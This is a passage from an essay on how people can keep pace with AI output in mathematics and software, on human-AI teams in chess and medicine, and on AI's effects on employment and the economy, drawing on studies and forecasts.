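People can do this part because the statements are short. One of the release's most important results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, has a 199-page paper and a nine-line Lean statement that uses a standard definition. Liehr and colleagues practice with a game in which AI writes two translations of a theorem and the players have to find the subtle mistake in one of them.

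#### AI reviewers

AI can also help people check papers that nobody has translated into Lean. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same thing. A human referee could easily have spent months on it, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems within hours.

STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini before they submitted papers for the 2026 conference. For 2027, reviewers may use language models if the authors consent, but remain responsible for the decisions. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) expects AI to make reviewing faster and better.

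AI reviewers are most useful when they find a specific mistake, because a person can then look at that line and check it. When they find nothing, the reader learns less. If the reviewer and the author are copies of the same model, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes the author missed. Authors can also use the same tools to write more papers, so the queue of papers waiting for review may not get shorter.

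#### Limits on submissions

Submissions to STOC doubled despite its limit of five papers per author. The limit restrains people who would submit dozens of papers, but has no effect on the number of authors. ICLR therefore limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. It still received 60,000 submissions.

A limit protects reviewers' time without increasing how much they can check. It turns away good papers along with bad ones, and ICLR's version is hardest on talented newcomers. Conferences may have no better choice at the moment, but anyone who wants to use a paper they refused will still have to check it.

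#### Simpler proofs

People can also rework a machine's proof until it is short enough to understand. Two computer scientists did this within days for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. lsernau's *grh-lean* offers a much shorter Lean version of the Riemann proof, although short code isn't necessarily easy to read.

Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, but around 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how the two sides agreed that the teams would look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate is a 1963 proof that runs to more than 250 pages and filled an entire journal issue. Teams would have 40 hours to find a better proof, and some would then spend two months improving and writing up their work with mentors.

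Spending two months on each result is a good way to learn mathematics, but it is far too slow to cover more than a small selection of what AI produces.

#### Tests instead of reading

Programmers can check code without reading every line by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. If the new version is about as long, reading it at 300 lines an hour would take nearly 1,800 hours, or most of a working year.

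Rewriting an existing program is an ideal case, because the old version shows what the new one should do. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct. Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to test. A program can pass all of them and still have a security hole, because an attacker will deliberately try situations the tests don't cover.

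### Where people can keep pace

People can keep pace where automatic checks are reliable and take little effort. If agents that write proofs also translate them into Lean, checking speeds up along with production, and the queue in the journal example never forms. People would only have to read the theorem statements. The same applies to software with thorough tests, and partly to security, where a program can confirm that a patch works but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it.

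A slow experiment, such as a trial that follows patients for five years, takes just as long however many hypotheses there are to test. A laboratory with more money can run more trials at once, and AI may design better ones, but testing is unlikely to keep up with the ideas AI can propose, so scientists will have to leave most of them untested.

Judgments of importance are hard to speed up for another reason. Braverman argues that a theorem's importance depends on what people value, so it isn't a fact for machines to discover. If someone learned at noon how to make gold, appraisers would be right to lower its price by dinner. Mathematicians can likewise change which results they reward when proofs become easy to produce. AI could help by predicting which results mathematicians would find interesting, but mathematicians who simply accept its ranking are no longer judging importance themselves.

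Mathematicians have never been able to read everything, so falling behind in this sense is partly familiar. But a difficult proof no longer shows that a person thought the question worth years of effort, a sign that used to help others decide what to read. Theoretical computer scientists are already reconsidering how they make such choices. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask in *FOCS community survey*, open until January 4, 2027, whether selecting the top papers should remain a priority for FOCS, the field's other leading conference.

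## Does a person working with AI do better than AI alone?

People might keep pace with machines by working alongside them instead of checking their output afterward. If accuracy is the goal, this makes sense only when the pair does better than the machine alone. Chess players have tested the idea for longer than almost anyone, and the human contribution shrank until it was hard to detect.

### How chess teams lost their edge

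After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which people and machines played as partners. He called the aim "a synthesis of the best of man and machine" in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010).

Eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008 let people enter with any help they liked. Two American amateurs using three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs had a better process for directing their machines. Human-computer teams usually won these events, although programs were already stronger than any person. But Nickel's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that the program Rybka came third without human help in a 2006 field of about 150.

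By 2014 the teams' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that teams led unaided programs 53.5 to 42.5 after 96 games. Teams scored about 65% with White, which moves first, and 45% with Black, so they would have scored about 55% if they had played each color equally often. By the chess rating formula, that is a lead of about 35 points. The best programs were gaining roughly 47 points a year, so a person with a year-old program would have been slightly weaker than the newest program alone.

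The human players chose between programs that disagreed, gave difficult positions more time and steered toward positions where the opposing program was weak. They also lost time operating the software and misread its output. As programs improved, people had fewer program errors to fix but kept making their own. In 2017 a program called Zor won a $20,000 tournament, and the best human-program team came third. Ozymandias, one of the entrants, counted about 89% of the games as draws (*IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). Ozymandias still thought teams were better than programs, but called the gap "negligible" (*$20,000 ICUC*).

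Programs can now choose between programs too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess AIs and switches when one gets stuck. It plays better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program it builds on.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program, so a person has the best possible chance to improve on the program's play. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recounts winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins by default after a player died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

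Chess is an extreme case, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. Once programs play almost perfectly, nobody can improve on them much. The writer Gwern estimates that human-computer teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. A commenter on *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) objects that such games have fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most human work. Gwern replies that the people who first drew lessons from chess teams did so when the lessons were comforting. Both have a point, but experiments on other kinds of work are a better guide.

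### What experiments on other work find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, in which the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone.

They measure both with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary:

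g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) ÷ standard deviation

A positive g favors the combination.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
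| The same, when the person was stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was stronger than the person | −0.54 |

So AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The result for creative tasks rests on only 34 measurements, and the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work suits human-AI teams because it combines coming up with ideas, which people may do better, with routine filling-in, which AI can do.

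The last two rows matter most for the future because, if AI overtakes people at more tasks, more work will move from the row where teams gain to the one where they lose.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The shortfall is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included a test of the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. Because the papers had to pass peer review first, the models they tested are older than those of late 2026.

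*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is more encouraging. It analyzed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough to beat the model alone. Chatting with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, still raised it by about 16 points. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

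The people who gained most were not always the best at solving problems alone, but they were better at working out what the AI knew and what it needed to be told. That skill may remain useful, but GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, and a model that gets only 2% wrong leaves a person almost nothing to correct, at least on questions of this kind.

### Doctors with chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference materials. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis, without knowing which group each answer came from.

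The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors got almost no benefit from a tool that did much better than they did.

The 92% comes from only three runs on six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. Doctors who wrote their own questions may have got worse answers. They may also have fixed on their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

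In two later trials, doctors scored higher with AI than without it. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* asked 92 doctors to make decisions about patient care, such as which treatment to start. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) used a chatbot redesigned to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and set out where they differed. Doctors scored 82–85% with this version and 75% with ordinary resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

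Better design can therefore recover much of the benefit that doctors missed in the first trial. But doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in any of the three trials, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models.

### Overruling good advice and accepting bad advice

When a person makes the final decision, the pair can lose accuracy if the person overrules the AI when it is right or follows it when it is wrong. Avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely, unless the person can tell when the AI is right.

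An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows how much the benefit of adding a person to AI depends on the person's own ability. The AI was 73% accurate at both tasks in the experiment. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with AI, which was better than either alone.

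If the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes, we can work out how often they disagree and how well people settled those disagreements.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 59% |
| Only the AI right | 33% | 14% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 5% |
| Share of disagreements a person must settle correctly to match the better of the two | 69% | 61% |
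| Share that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |

People who knew little about fake reviews were also poor at judging when to trust the AI about them. Suppose the AI improves to 95% accuracy and the person scores 75%. When the two disagreed, the person would be right only about one time in seven. The person would have to settle 86% of these disagreements correctly to match the AI's accuracy, and settling all of them correctly would raise accuracy only to about 99%.

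In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied the same problem with simulated chess teams. One program imitated human players, another had taught itself, and a "manager" program chose between their moves when they disagreed. When the two players were about equally strong, they scored 40% and 35% alone, and the team scored 54% with the best realistic manager. With a manager that could simulate how each choice would turn out, it scored 80%. When the self-taught program was much stronger, no realistic manager improved on its score, but the one with foresight still did. The weaker player still found some better moves, but the realistic managers couldn't tell in advance which they were.

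People also follow bad advice. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed an experiment in which people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't discuss either with the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A conversation at least lets a person ask why or point out something the AI missed.

One way around the problem is to pool answers from people and AI instead of asking a person to judge each disagreement. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from several people and AI models for more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were the most accurate, because people and AI made different mistakes that partly canceled out. Pooling works less well if people and AI have learned from the same literature and share its errors, according to *The Past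 and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

A person and an AI can also divide the work. Suppose the AI gets 95% of routine cases right and 60% of unusual ones, while the person gets 80% of both. If one case in five is unusual, the AI alone scores 88%. Giving the person only the unusual cases raises the total to 92%, and the person handles a fifth of the cases. *AutoAnalysis* found that studies that divided the work tended to report better results, though they may have differed in other ways too. To divide the work this way, someone must also recognize an unusual case before the AI gets it wrong.

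### Can people learn from machines?

A person might also use AI as a teacher and become a better partner or judge. The clearest evidence that this can work is from Go. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on AlphaGo's methods came out. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved most. Korean players who had no access to the program during military service didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the program caused the gains.

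In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions had also become more novel, and that novelty was associated with better moves. Players had apparently found new ideas as well as copying those of AI. But they did not catch up with AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. Go students have an exact record of every move and a program that can score it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems.

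Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results:

- In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most.
- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor, much like those without one (*One Click Away*). Students seldom used the tutor.
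- At an American university, Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*). That would move a middling student to about the 36th percentile.

The three trials differ in age group, subject and country, so they can't isolate the cause. Their results fit the idea that AI helps when a teacher makes students work with it and can hurt when students use it to avoid the work, but none of the trials proves this.

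Experts can also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the main result of a 2025 study of doctors who had begun using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

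*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for beginners, who performed better later if they had trained with AI, but the study covered only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* still describes the evidence as scarce. If doctors do lose skill by using AI, they also become a weaker safeguard, because a doctor who finds fewer growths alone will notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

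### What a person can add to a better machine

When accuracy is the goal, the most durable reason to keep a person involved is local knowledge, meaning facts that nobody has given the AI. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors had already examined the patients, decided what was relevant and written it down. A doctor in the room may notice that a patient is hiding how much they drink, or know that the nearest scanner is broken. Such knowledge can make a person useful even if the AI reasons better from the same facts. The advantage shrinks as AI gets access to more of those facts, for example by listening to the appointment.

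A person can contribute local knowledge without making the final decision. A doctor improves the AI's answer by telling it about a patient's drinking, but will probably make the result worse by overruling it on a question of pure reasoning.

There would be other reasons to involve a person even if the AI never made a mistake. Somebody has to decide what the work is for. One patient may prefer a treatment that offers two more years of life, while another prefers one with fewer side effects. An AI can predict the consequences of each choice more accurately than a doctor, but the prediction doesn't determine which the patient should want.

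Accountability is also separate from accuracy. A patient who has been harmed can question a doctor, sue, or ask a regulator to revoke the doctor's license. But laws could hold the hospital or the AI company accountable instead, so accountability doesn't require a doctor to approve every case. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping a person only "ceremonially 'in the loop'". A doctor who approves whatever the AI recommends can be blamed for a mistake but doesn't make the patient any safer, and a doctor who often overrules a better AI may do harm. In the hotel-review experiment, human control led to four more mistakes per hundred cases.

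These roles also take very different amounts of time. Doctors using GPT-4 in the first trial spent a median of 519 seconds on each case. At that pace, a doctor would finish about 55 cases in an eight-hour day, however quickly the chatbot answered. Setting a hospital's goals takes many hours of argument, but people can do it once and apply the result to thousands of patients.

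## How soon would jobs and the economy change?

AI could match skilled professionals years before employers replace many of them. A hospital may keep doctors in charge for legal reasons even where they don't improve accuracy, and other employers also have reasons to move slowly. For most workers, this delay matters as much as when AGI arrives.

### Why employers may not replace people at once

An employer has to connect the AI to the firm's records, decide what it may do unsupervised and rearrange employees' work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the adoption of electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant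 hiring and training people differently.

Firms also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI may have to learn it separately in each firm, and some firms won't want to share confidential data with an AI company.

Testing takes longer where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem first.

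Doctors also face malpractice suits and professional codes, and regulators have to approve medical devices. Adopting even an obvious improvement can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing.

### Nine tasks out of ten

According to the weak-link argument, one task that AI can't do may be enough to keep people in a job. Suppose a firm employs 100 architects, and every project requires ten tasks that take equal time. AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly, but somebody still has to visit the site. The firm still needs architects, but each one can now spend all week on site visits and complete ten times as many projects.

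The number of architects the firm needs then depends on how many projects clients want and how much time the site visits took to begin with.

| Demand for projects | Site visits took a tenth of the time | Site visits took half the time | AI does all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 architects | 50 | 0 |
| Doubles | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Grows tenfold | 100 | 500 | 0 |

The weak link can therefore preserve the occupation even as most people in it lose their jobs. Cheaper designs would attract more clients, but probably not the tenfold increase needed to keep every architect employed. The last column shows why forecasters care so much about AI that can do a whole job. With unchanged demand and equal tasks, automating the ninth task cuts the number of architects from 20 to 10, and automating the tenth eliminates the remaining 10.

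The bottleneck can also be outside the job. If the city takes six months to issue a building permit, producing the drawings instantly won't get a house built much sooner.

### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve very quickly, because most of the delays have nothing to do with ability. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, leaving people to control AI systems and decide how to use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated in November that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will.

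The opposing view is that sufficiently general AI could join a firm as a new employee does. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people already consult language models the way a lawyer consults a paralegal, without a long installation project. It also argues that the boldest adopters will determine the pace of change, rather than cautious ones such as hospitals. The group concedes that factories will be harder to automate because they need robots and new equipment. But its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption in fields such as dentistry would hardly affect it.

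The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys used different questions, both are now old, and neither measured whether AI had replaced any doctors.

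A drop-in AI worker would remove some delays more easily than others. It could use a firm's existing software and, if it could learn on the job, pick up unwritten knowledge from colleagues. But it would still lack the license needed to practice medicine and the body needed to inspect a building. New companies may adopt it fastest, because they have no old routines to change. Competition from them would then affect existing firms, even those that never reorganized.

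In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one of the few job forecasts with a deadline, predicting that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). He also suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% in that time.

#### What would prove either side wrong?

Both groups signed a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed.

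Narayanan and Kapoor have also named earlier signs that they might be wrong. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* quotes Narayanan as saying that his view would be weakened if skills learned from games carried over well to open-ended tasks, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations of the real world. Such simulations would let AI practice without waiting for real customers. He and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

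In mid-2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make the usual objections irrelevant. That forecast will have failed if 2035 passes without such a loop. Slow adoption before then wouldn't refute it, because the group agreed in a joint statement that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists.

Events before 2029 may therefore do little to settle the dispute. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, and both expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029. They also expected AI to remain unable to discover new science independently, which has already proved wrong in mathematics. But a proof doesn't require customers, permits or a laboratory, so the mathematics results barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about adoption.

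### What economists and others expect

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about AI progress with a guess about how the economy will respond. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average. They first gave their overall forecasts for the United States, then new ones that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

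In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

The table gives the median forecasts for around 2050. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The AI experts are the company staff and policy researchers combined.

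| Group | Yearly GDP growth, overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation rate, overall | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For 2025–2029, every group's overall forecast was for growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate. Growth of 3.5% would double the economy in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The U.S. economy grew faster than either rate from 1951 to 1973, averaging about 4% a year.

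Much of the fall in participation comes from an aging population. To isolate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' rapid forecast for 2050 with their slow one of 59.2%. The rapid forecast was 4.2 percentage points lower. Among about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is roughly 11 million fewer people in the labor force, which the paper rounds to 10 million.

Office work holds up surprisingly well in these forecasts. Economists expected white-collar jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labor force in 2025 to 22% in 2050, or to stay near 20% if AI progress is rapid. They expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink much more in the rapid scenario, to 8%, presumably because that scenario includes capable robots. Superforecasters expected a smaller white-collar share, 16%.

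These are mild effects for a world in which machines beat people at most tasks. The economists most often explained them by slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and aging. But those past technologies needed people to operate them, whereas the rapid scenario includes AI that can do research on its own. Published models differ far more than the medians do. Karger and colleagues cite one in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and another in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI while wages collapse.

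The economists weren't confident either. Their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that, under rapid progress, participation would be below 45% in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes concerned how the economy would respond to very capable AI rather than how quickly it would arrive, so better forecasts of AGI would resolve only part of it.

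Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. The survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in AI.

### How much people use AI at work

In August 2024, American workers used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours. By the end of 2025, AI was helping with 5.7% of work, more than most forecasters had expected.

A new technology often spreads along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of work done with it to work done without it doubles at regular intervals. If these figures measure roughly the same thing and growth continues at that pace, AI will help with half of all work by mid-2027 if the 2024 figure was 0.5%, or by spring 2033 if it was 3.5%. The data are too imprecise to show whether adoption is fast or very fast, and they measure help with work, which is much easier than taking over a job.

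The 2024 estimate implied that AI raised labor productivity by a quarter of the share of working hours in which people used it, so a 2% share would add 0.5%. At the same ratio, a 5.7% share would have added about 1.4% by the end of 2025. That is just under half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. Karger and colleagues put growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) at about 1% a year over the five years to 2025. That rate shows no surge, but the period ended just as coding agents were becoming far more useful.

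By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of more than $100 billion a year, enough to pay a million people $100,000 each. That is about 0.6% of the American labor force of around 167 million. Much of the revenue comes from consumers and other countries, so American employers' spending would cover an even smaller share.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distrust the number of users as a measure of serious AI use. Revenue is a better guide, because someone who tries a chatbot once counts as a user but pays little or nothing. The rapid growth of AI revenue is some evidence against the view that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. But revenue doesn't show whether firms bought AI to replace staff or to get more done with the staff they had.

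### Has knowledge work shrunk?

Knowledge work as a whole has not shrunk so far. The best evidence comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers, which ADP supplied to researchers at Stanford. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no widespread job losses through June. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI, which is how much of the work AI could do or assist with. A few occupations are exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, report substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

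Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% is how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind that in less exposed ones, not the share of young workers laid off. Suppose 100 young people worked in an exposed occupation in 2022, and employment in less exposed occupations then grew by 10%. Keeping pace would mean 110 jobs, and a 19% gap would leave 89. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving or losing jobs. The gap is largest where people mainly use AI to do tasks in place of workers. In occupations where AI mostly assists workers, employment has been flat or rising.

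The gap is growing. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that by the same measure it was about 15% in July 2025. The November 2025 version of the paper reported 16%, but that figure adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so it isn't comparable. If the gap keeps growing by four percentage points every 11 months, it will reach about 36% in May 2030, Amodei's deadline. That would be a disaster for many graduates, but still short of half of all entry-level office jobs. Sam Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

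#### Why the cause is still uncertain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, so these factors don't fully explain it. But it narrows when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Once the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on how they set up the analysis.

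Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this result.

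Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. A modest rise in unemployment could also be statistically insignificant in a survey that includes few recent graduates.

Studies of individual firms should give a clearer answer, because the firms that use AI most should cut young staff most if AI is the cause. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers, but no link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations had also fallen, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that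 used AI heavily and other firms.

These results weaken the case that AI is responsible, but they don't rule it out. Total employment can stay level while firms hire fewer beginners and keep more of their experienced staff. A firm may also leave a junior post empty because AI might do the work next year, and it would appear in the data as one that cut hiring without using AI.
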